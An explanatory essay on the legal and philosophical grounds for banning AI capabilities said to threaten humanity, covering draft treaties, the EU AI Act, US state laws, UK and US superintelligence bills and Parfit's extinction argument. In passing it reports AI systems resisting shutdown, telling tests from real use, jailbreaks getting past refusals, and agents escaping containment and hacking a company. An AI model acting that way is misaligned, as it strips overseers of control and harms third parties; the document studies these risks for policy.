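# Grounds for prohibiting AI capabilities that threaten humanity as a whole

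## What does it mean to prohibit an AI capability for the sake of humanity?

A capability prohibition is a rule against building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a certain ability, whatever its owner intends to use it for. Such rules are rare. Governments mostly regulate technologies, including AI, by their uses or the harm they do. Since 2024, however, scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked for bans on a short list of abilities, citing danger to humanity. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of AI scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), opens with a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". More than 300 public figures have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross on any terms.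 In September 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, usually meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

People can defend such a ban on two kinds of grounds. An individual-level ground is harm, or risk of harm, to particular people, even if no one can name them in advance. For example, a law against selling contaminated milk protects whoever would have drunk it. A humanity-level ground is a danger to humanity as a whole. Supporters of AI bans often use both. At the September announcement, Sanders spoke of the future of humanity, and the bill's co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, spoke of the lives of Americans. Whether the humanity-level ground adds anything, and whether it could justify a ban alone,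 depends on what the law forbids and on what "humanity" means.

### Uses, systems and capabilities

A legislature that prohibits an AI capability forbids anyone to build a model that can do a particular thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. It could instead forbid people to use a model to make a pathogen, or forbid a whole class of systems defined by a measurable feature such as size. A ban on use restricts users and leaves the model in place, while the other two bans restrict developers.

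Drafters favor measurable features because inspectors can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. This limit is a proxy for the abilities people fear. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how to predict those abilities from the amount of computation.

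A capability prohibition is stricter than a rule about behaviour, because it requires that the model lack the ability. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, lists unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance, alongside unacceptable behaviours, such as helping a user who asks for a biological weapon. A model that has learned to refuse such requests may still hold the knowledge, and a user can reach it by finding a way round the refusal (a "jailbreak").

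Existing AI rules prohibit uses far more often than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and finds 90 prohibitions on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. About half of the use bans are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and none of the 127 prohibitions contains a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues point out that the focus on uses is a disadvantage, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can act on a use or an outcome only after the misconduct or the harm. This is the main reason to ban capabilities when the harm would leave nobody alive to prosecute it.

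Prohibiting a capability requires a test that can reliably detect it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) doubts that a statute could easily define when a machine becomes too much like a human mind.

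### Permanent bans, moratoria and licences

A permanent prohibition has no built-in end, while a moratorium is a prohibition meant to end when stated conditions hold. Licensing allows the activity to anyone who first satisfies an authority. The Statement on Superintelligence, which by Chesterman's account some 68,000 people signed in late 2025, calls for a moratorium, since its prohibition is "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scher and colleagues also want a halt that lasts until developers can proceed safely, potentially for decades, but they add licensing for some smaller training runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and those below that range would need neither. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, combines all three approaches, with a permanent ban on superintelligence,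 a pause on other advanced AI until a new regulator is running, and reviews of models after that.

The choice between a permanent ban and a moratorium affects what a supporter has to argue. If the reason for a ban is that nobody can control superintelligence, that reason no longer holds once somebody can, so it supports only a moratorium. Anyone who wants the ban to continue after that needs a further reason. They might argue that no demonstration of control could ever be good enough, given the stakes, or that humans should not live under minds greater than their own, however kindly those minds behave.

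### Ground, trigger and proof

The ground of a law is the reason for having it, its trigger is the conduct or thing it forbids, and its proof is what a prosecutor or regulator must establish in a single case. These can differ widely. The ground of a speed limit is preventing death and injury on the road, but the trigger is driving above a certain speed, and the police need to prove only the speed. It is no defence that the road was empty. Many legal systems also have endangerment offences, which make it a crime to create a risk, whether or not anyone is proved to have been harmed.

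The limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose works like a speed limit. Its ground is human extinction, but an inspector would only have to prove the number of operations. A law can instead include the danger in its trigger, so that the danger itself must be proved. The political theorist McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes a crime of "postericide", intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Nobody has to die for the crime to be complete, but a court would have to find that the particular conduct was fit to have that result. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. The ground for this crime is close to McKinnon's, but the trigger is much narrower because it requires intent. A company that recklessly risked everyone's life without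 intending to destroy humanity might commit postericide but would not commit omnicide.

Sanders and Casar also make the danger itself a trigger, since one part of their definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". An agency would have to decide whether a given system could do this, and it could not safely test that by letting the system try.

The objection that superintelligence has not hurt anyone yet is weaker than it sounds when aimed at the legal form of a prohibition, because plenty of laws don't require an injury. It has more force against the ground for prohibition, because it raises the question of how the legislature knows that superintelligence is dangerous.

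### Three meanings of "humanity"

Bioy (2015) observes in *The Use of the Notion of Humanity in French Law* that French has one word, *humanité*, where English has at least five, and that French lawyers use it to mean a group of people, a species, and a quality that each person has. The English phrase "a danger to humanity" is hardly more precise.

"Humanity" may mean everyone now alive, some eight billion people. A danger to humanity in this sense is a danger to each of them, and a legislator could justify a ban by the sum of those individual risks. This justification differs only in scale from that for other laws that protect individuals. It does not depend on humanity having interests of its own, apart from those of its members.

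"Humanity" may mean the species continuing through time. On this reading, the loss in an extinction includes everyone who would have been born and whatever they would have done. Suppose a contaminant left all living people healthy but sterile. Many would grieve for the children they had wanted, and that is a harm to individuals. But much of what seems terrible about the case is that nobody comes afterwards, and it is hard to identify a living person whom that injures. A ban on this ground protects people who do not exist and never will if the danger comes about. McKinnon wants a law of postericide to protect both present and future people, so her proposal draws on this meaning as well as on the danger to the living.

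Or they may mean human nature or human standing: the dignity each person has as a human being, or the position of humans as the ones who run their own affairs. This can suffer with nobody dead and new generations still arriving. It also works differently where people consent. A person can usually waive a protection that exists for that person's own sake. Bioy describes dignity in French law as partly a duty that individuals carry, and takes the French dwarf-tossing case as its emblem, in which the authorities could stop the show although the man whom the customers threw wanted to go on. (French law bans reproductive cloning partly in the name of the human species, and legislators wrote that ban before the first offence.)

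For AI, the corresponding worry is about who rules. Chesterman interprets the revolt against "thinking machines" in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels as a political effort to stop people from handing their judgment, and with it their sovereignty, to nonhuman minds. That worry would remain even if the machines governed well or most people had voted for them.

### How AI could threaten everyone

The best-known argument is that people could lose control of an AI system. Modern systems get their behaviour from an automated training process, not from line-by-line instructions. The process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice, or set the numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. If a system's goals differ from its makers', the damage is limited while people can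 correct it or switch it off. They might lose that ability if the system became far better than people at planning, hacking and research. It could then kill everyone, either deliberately, to keep humans from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. This could happen quickly if AI research were automated, with AI systems designing better ones in a loop that takes months or a few years. Experts disagree about the odds, though Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction at around one in ten.

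*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes literal extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern its own future, which people might well survive. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could happen without a coup, as AI displaces human labour and thought across society and people gradually lose influence until they can no longer recover it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. Someone could also cause a catastrophe deliberately by using AI to engineer a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop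 biological weapons. Scher and colleagues worry more about loss of control, because they think humanity would probably survive misuse of that sort.

### Who would be hurt

A ban on AI help with biological weapons is easy to justify without any premise about humanity as a whole. The victims are whoever catches the disease, and like the drinkers of the contaminated milk, they can't be named in advance. The ban would make sense even if the worst possible outbreak killed only a thousand people. A pathogen that threatened nearly everyone would add a humanity-level ground. Although such a ban is easy to justify, Schwab and colleagues found only one AI prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. They left out national-security and defence rules, which may contain others.

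Escape from shutdown is harder to classify. A system that evades its operators and then does nothing hurts no one, but a similar kind of escape has already had a victim. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Escaping containment is not quite the same as resisting shutdown, but in both cases the operator loses control of the system. The victim here was an identifiable company, which a law against computer intrusion protects without any appeal to humanity as a whole.

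The better reason to ban AI systems that can resist shutdown is that people need to be able to shut a system down when something else goes wrong. Legislators require brakes on cars to protect whoever might be in the road, and they could require a working off-switch on AI systems for the same reason. Protecting individuals is enough to justify much of this ban. The argument depends on the danger to humanity as a whole only where an escaped system could grow beyond recapture.

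Automated AI research does not directly harm anyone. It produces better software, much of which would help people. The danger is that it might later lead to superintelligence, so a ban has to be justified by the dangers of superintelligence, which makes the ban less precise. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. Another, formerly of a leading lab, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A supporter of the ban can still explain how this research could lead to the deaths of particular people, but the explanation depends on a system that does not yet exist.

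Banning superintelligence seems to require more than individual-level grounds, but those grounds do apply if the feared outcome is that everyone dies. Each of the world's eight billion people would face a risk of death and have an ordinary complaint against whoever imposes it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban on grounds of both extinction and national security in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence institute RUSI. He contrasts superintelligence with a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

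That reasoning does not cover two losses. The first is the loss of future people, since those who never come to exist cannot complain of a risk in this way. The second is humanity's loss of control over its future. Under disempowerment, everyone would lose some freedom but might live longer and more comfortably than before. Hardly any single person governs humanity's future now, so hardly anyone would individually lose much of that power, and the loss appears only when we count people together.

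### The missing victim

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable and unmanageable. But prohibitions usually come after people have been harmed. Chemical weapons and landmines had killed and maimed a great many people before states banned them, while superintelligence has not killed anyone.

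The law already protects unnamed victims and punishes people for merely creating risk, but prohibiting an AI capability for the sake of humanity is puzzling because it involves both in an extreme form. The victim is everyone, or nobody in particular if the loss is a future that no living person owned. The harm has never happened, so nobody can work out its frequency from past cases, and after an extinction no court would exist to provide a remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Conclusive data about extinction would arrive too late to use. A mistaken ban would also have victims whom nobody can name in advance, such as patients who go without medicines that the forbidden systems would have discovered.

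## What grounds do today's AI laws and the bills to ban superintelligence give?

The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States protect people whom an official could, in principle, count. Danger to humanity as a whole appears in open letters, a draft treaty and one American bill, whose sponsors immediately link it to the fate of the US government. The British bill to ban superintelligence comes from a campaign group that warns of human extinction, but its legal basis is damage to UK security. Danger to humanity features much more in speeches supporting these bills than in their text.

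### The statutes already passed

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known AI prohibitions. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, forbids the sale or use of AI for practices such as social scoring, inferring employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ground is clearest in the clause on manipulation, which applies only where the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that the banned practices conflict with European values, including human dignity. That dignity belongs to the person being scored or manipulated, so this ground also concerns individuals.

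Another part of the Act comes closer to addressing harm to humanity as a whole. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A recital on these risks lists unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models, fears that also drive the campaigns for a ban. But the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community.

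Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Supporters of bans can fairly say that a legislature has already accepted society's collective interest as a reason to act against an AI model, but the precedent is weak. Society comes last in a list whose other items nearly always apply too, so the Commission could act against almost any dangerous model without relying on society's interest.

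California and New York define catastrophic risk from AI by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a rule against releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments in 2026 lowered the threshold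 to California's and dropped the rule, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but neither bans building a model.

Under these definitions, an incident that killed 51 people and one that killed everyone fall into the same legal class. That does little harm in a transparency law, but it would matter in a prohibition. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, yet governments license airliners rather than ban them, so a threshold of 50 deaths can't explain why superintelligence should be banned. The words "single incident" also exclude the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would not happen on any identifiable day.

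Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill for a federal testing programme gives the same kind of grounds. Its text, reproduced on congress.wiki, cites risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets, and one of the bill's purposes is to help Congress "safeguard American citizens".

### A British bill about British security

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets out a ban on superintelligence in 42 clauses. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*) and published it on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government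 support, and Stan reported that the government did not support this one (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November but seems not to have happened. Sobel's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day, or the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. That description would hardly be accurate if MPs had debated a superintelligence ban six days earlier.

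Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as any AI that "can cause serious damage" to British security through its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or disable "relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, but not Parliament or the courts. The definition in the version Sobel introduced is almost the same as in ControlAI's draft of May 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the later version with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The law firm's outline of the bill's other provisions (curbs on precursors, new offences, fines and prison, a duty to seek a global ban) is also consistent with the draft. The details and clause numbers that follow come from the May draft.

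Neither "humanity" nor "extinction" occurs in the draft. Sobel argues for the bill first on the ground that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control, and then on the ground of sovereignty. He told the Commons that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In an article for PoliticsHome, he writes of a threat to both global and national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal that he supported, had a more international definition, which covered systems able to "upend international stability" as well as compromise national security and escape oversight.

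A national legislature has reasons to prefer the narrower wording. Ministers, police and judges already work with the idea of national security, and clause 3 doesn't require anyone to define humanity or decide what people owe it. In the extreme case, the bill would cover the same systems under either wording, because a system that could kill everyone on Earth could also defeat the British army.

Suppose ministers hand more and more decisions to an AI system because it decides better than they do, and voters approve. The system displaces human authorities, but a prosecutor would struggle to show serious damage to the country's security. The words "can cause" might still cover this case, since a system that the government trusts might be able to turn on it, but the objection would then rest on possible betrayal. Clause 3 doesn't support the view that people should go on governing themselves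 even if the system would never betray them.

Clause 3 also covers systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Clause 2 defines an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A hacking program that could knock out police communications across the country might well satisfy both clauses, even if it could do nothing else. But the offences cover only activities in the United Kingdom, so a company in California would not break British law by building a system able to overpower the British state. Clause 32 therefore obliges the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban.

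### Precursors and recklessness

Most of the bill deals with warning signs, because it would be too late to prosecute a system's makers after it had overpowered the army. The Home Secretary must designate four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do each of these independently, but it can still count as independent if a human helper only carries out its directions.

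Clause 5 treats hacking, manipulation and weapons design as precursor skills, meaning skills whose growth is "indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. A legislature could instead restrict them to protect the people they hurt. The difference between these two grounds is clearest for the skill of acquiring money. A model that gets better at earning may hurt nobody, but it could use the money to rent computers and hire people, and so depend less on its owners.

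Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, make sure that training does not reward the skills, and look for related abilities that might carry over. That last duty could be very broad. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it, so a developer may be unable to limit a model's hacking ability without also limiting its programming ability. As some protection against overreach, the Home Secretary must give Parliament the evidence that the rules restrict no more than the threat requires before making them, and must review that assessment at least every six months.

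Clause 7 is harsher. It makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, and facilitation includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Good intentions are no defence, so a security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, to find weaknesses before criminals did, would seem to commit the bill's gravest offence.

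The ban on automated AI research works by a similar extension. Clause 6 covers the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", and clause 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in such activities. A system has material autonomy if it settles or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore keep its automated laboratory by having an employee approve each stage in advance. Clause 5, which covers the precursor skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 has no such wording, so perfunctory approval might be enough to make the research lawful. This is a serious gap if the fear is that research will run faster than people can follow.

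A developer who has no wish to build superintelligence can still commit the clause 7 offence through recklessness. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the developer's activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It must also show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. Clause 8 makes both steps easier. It presumes the substantial risk wherever the work has a material connection with an improvement in a precursor skill. It also treats a relevant breach of the official precautions as enough to prove recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary. (Courts may have doubts about the vagueness of some of these terms and their fairness to defendants.)

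When judging recklessness, the court must give weight to any extra precautions the developer took, except those meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists, such as a laboratory's plan for controlling its system. This is consistent with Sobel's premise, because if nobody can control such a system, a plan to do so is not much of a precaution. But it also means the bill makes no provision for someone solving the control problem, so Parliament would then have to repeal or amend the ban. The ban is therefore permanent in form, although its main argument, that control is impossible at present, supports only a moratorium.

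Under the draft, individuals face up to life imprisonment for the superintelligence offences and for automated AI research. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continues. The court must normally order the destruction of the models, data and equipment involved. Britain already allows life sentences for sabotage on behalf of a foreign power, so the maximum has a precedent in national-security law. It is harder to find a precedent for giving a life sentence to someone who let software choose its own experiments. The penalty looks more proportionate if the aim is to prevent extinction, but the draft never mentions extinction.

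A drafting error in clause 20 attaches the fine for ignoring the precautions to subsection 13(7), which contains the minister's duty to review the assessment, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence.

### An American bill about humanity

The official summary of Sanders and Casar's bill gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence, one of which explicitly refers to humanity. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" people's mental abilities across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

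The second definition comes closer than anything else in these bills to a legal ground based on harm to humanity as a whole, but its phrase about the US government is strange. Read literally, it treats the fall of one government as a way of disempowering humanity, though most people don't live under that government and some would feel freer without it. "Undermining" is also weaker than overthrowing, and many people would say that a flood of machine-written propaganda undermines a government. The sponsors presumably wanted an example that an American court could recognise. But that example is so much easier to prove than the disempowerment of humanity that prosecutors would probably rely on it, and the American definition would then work much like the British one.

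Accounts of the bill's definition of superintelligence differ. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from the Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. It doesn't mention systems that only match that ability, and it adds the "destruction" of humanity to its disempowerment. The 3 September announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. The summary instead says that a new federal agency would supervise developers in removing that ability. The difference would matter to a company whose model had once evaded shutdown, because the same agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the company could have to destroy the model rather than modify it.

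Sanders also argues in his own statement that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity. This objection is to the people who would control a superintelligence, so it would hold even if the system obeyed its owner perfectly. The second definition can accommodate this ground because it covers a system able to disempower humanity, even if the system would do so only on its owner's orders. The British definition also covers such a system, provided the system could damage British security.

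Under the American proposal, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". Its sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press both date the proposal to 23 September, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

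### Open letters and a draft treaty

Public statements can list many grounds because they don't have to be enforceable. The preamble to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and possible extinction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

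Long lists like these let people who disagree about the danger sign the same document, but they make it harder to decide whether the reason for a ban has gone. If the risk of death were the only ground of the Statement's signatories, a scientific consensus on safety would be enough to end their prohibition. The signatories also ask for public support, which suggests another ground, that people should have a say in whether to share the world with such systems. That ground would still apply if the systems were proved safe.

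The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California has a single purpose, to prevent human extinction. Its operative rules concern chips, training runs and research.

### Defining the banned system by outcome

A definition by outcome covers the systems that could bring about the feared result. Clause 3 of the British bill and the American phrase about disempowering humanity both work this way. The advantage of such a definition is that it closely matches the reason for the law, since it covers dangerous systems of any design or cost without also covering brilliant but harmless ones.

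The agency cannot safely test whether a system can defeat the police, and the answer depends on the system itself, how well the police protect their networks, how many copies of the system are running, and what its owner has connected it to. The same model might count as a superintelligence under clause 3 when it runs on ten thousand machines but not on one. It might also stop counting as one after the government made its own computers more secure. A developer trying to obey the law would need to know facts about national defence that no government would disclose.

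So a prohibition can hardly rely on the outcome for everyday enforcement, and the British bill doesn't. Prosecutors would mostly use its provisions on precursor skills and its ban on automated research, while clause 3 gives the reason those things are crimes.

### Defining it by ability

An agency can test abilities before release, though some models can now distinguish a test from real use. The drafter then has to define those abilities by comparing the machine with people, and specify which people, at which tasks, and by how much the machine must outperform them.

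The phrase "match or exceed" in the American summary leaves all of these questions open. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult, leading AI systems in public use almost certainly qualify already. They translate between dozens of languages, write working programs, summarise legal documents and pass professional examinations, which most adults cannot all do. Their weaknesses would not exclude them, because the definition requires only a broad range of domains or tasks. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced their bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. If Brockman was right, the first definition covers a product already on sale.

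The rest of the bill counts against that reading. If every leading model were already a superintelligence, the temporary pause on other advanced AI would apply to little, and judges generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. A court could take "human" to mean the best human experts, or "a broad range" to mean nearly everything. Still, an agency that must supervise the destruction of superintelligence should not have to guess whether the definition covers chatbots already in use.

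The Statement on Superintelligence sets a higher bar. Its preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no chatbot now on sale does. The higher bar is a drawback for anyone who takes the danger seriously, because a system could become impossible to control long before it outperformed every human at everything. Skill at hacking, planning and persuasion might be enough, even if the system did other tasks badly. If automated research moved quickly, AI might go from matching people to far exceeding them in only months. A drafter could then defend a ban on systems that "match" people as a safety margin. The honest course would be to call it a ban on human-level AI and argue for that, which is much more to ask of the public.

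### Defining it by inputs

Inputs, such as the computation used in training, are the easiest triggers to count. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ and California's duties begin above 10²⁶. The treaty would therefore forbid some models that the EU does not presume to pose systemic risk. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the treaty, OpenAI would have had to stop about a twentieth of the way through, although GPT-4 did not disempower anyone. Supporters of the treaty can accept this, since they would rather forbid many safe models than permit one fatal one, but it shows that a trigger that is easy to count can be a poor measure of the danger that justifies it.

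The limit also becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. Officials could keep lowering the limit until it covered university departments and eventually hobbyists. Or they could restrict the research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. That would shift the ban from machines to ideas, which people can develop without a warehouse full of chips.

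ControlAI's bill regulates computing power more lightly. Large suppliers would have to record who bought how much and for what, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence, but no amount of computing would itself be illegal. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from March 2026, would restrict data centers themselves. Someone could support that kind of restriction because of electricity prices or noise, without considering danger to humanity. That helps build a coalition, but it does little to show whether danger to humanity is a good reason for a ban.

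A legislature can also give an official the power to stop particular projects, instead of defining the forbidden system in law. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and argued against a general pause. The official could consider a model's size, its test results and its developer's safeguards together, and change course as the evidence changed. Companies would have no fixed threshold to stay just below. But the law would still have to specify which risks justify blocking a project. An official who may act on a risk of 51 deaths would stop different projects from one who may act only on a threat to national security. Neither would have clear authority to stop a system that was likely to leave everyone alive and comfortable but no longer in charge.

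## Is the end of humanity worse than the deaths of everyone alive?

Danger to humanity is a separate reason for a ban only if humanity's end would be bad in some way beyond its effect on the people alive at the time. Otherwise, extinction is just the disaster with the highest possible death toll, and legislators need only count the people affected. Much of the philosophical debate starts from a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

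Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He took it as obvious that each is worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, which is greater in number of deaths. With today's population of about eight billion, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add another 80 million deaths. Parfit believed that the second difference was very much greater.

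His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Eighty million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, could rebuild and live through the rest of the day. (If they could not, the smaller war would already have cost most of the future, and Parfit's gap would shrink.)

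A long future isn't valuable just because it is long, since a billion years of misery would be worse than an empty planet. Parfit expected two groups to agree with him: utilitarians, who count happiness, and people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Coghlan, in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*, takes Parfit's main concern to be progress in ethics, which Parfit thought hardly anyone had studied systematically without religion before about 1960. That reading probably relies too much on the surrounding pages, because Parfit bases the comparison on a fact that both groups can use. But Coghlan is right that the argument needs an account of what the future would contain and why its loss matters.

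### Why future people can't be the victims

The claim that extinction wrongs future generations, in its simple form, runs into what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive at a different time have a different child. A large public decision affects where so many people work, whom they meet and when they conceive that, after a century or two, there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

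Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which causes a catastrophe centuries later. The people it kills would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice did not make them worse off, and Parfit accepts that such choices are "worse for no one". He is still sure there must be an objection to the risky policy, but admits that he cannot find the principle behind it. He also remarks that officials deciding on nuclear energy had better not hear about the problem, because the false belief that a risky policy would make future people worse off makes them more likely to decide rightly.

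Suppose a government permits superintelligence in 2030 and the system kills everyone in 2130. Almost everyone alive in 2130 would owe their existence partly to that permission, but a lawyer could still reasonably argue that it wronged them. People who will exist can have a right not to be killed, whatever brought them into being. Someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even if the digging changed who was born.

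The reply does not cover the people who would have lived after 2130. They never exist, so they have no rights, and they have no actual life to compare with the one they might have had. McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide can protect the victims of 2130 but not these later people. Anyone who wants to count the loss of the later centuries must either show that it harms a living person or hold that it is bad without being bad for anybody, which appeals to what philosophers call impersonal value.

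### Counting the lives that never happen

Utilitarians who accept the total view hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) recounts the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that there will be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasts another ten million years with a steady population and lives of a hundred years. Advocates of this view who include digital minds running on computers across the universe estimate at least 10⁵⁸ future people. Even on Sagan's figure, the deaths of eight billion people are less than a fiftieth of one per cent of the lives at stake, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives.

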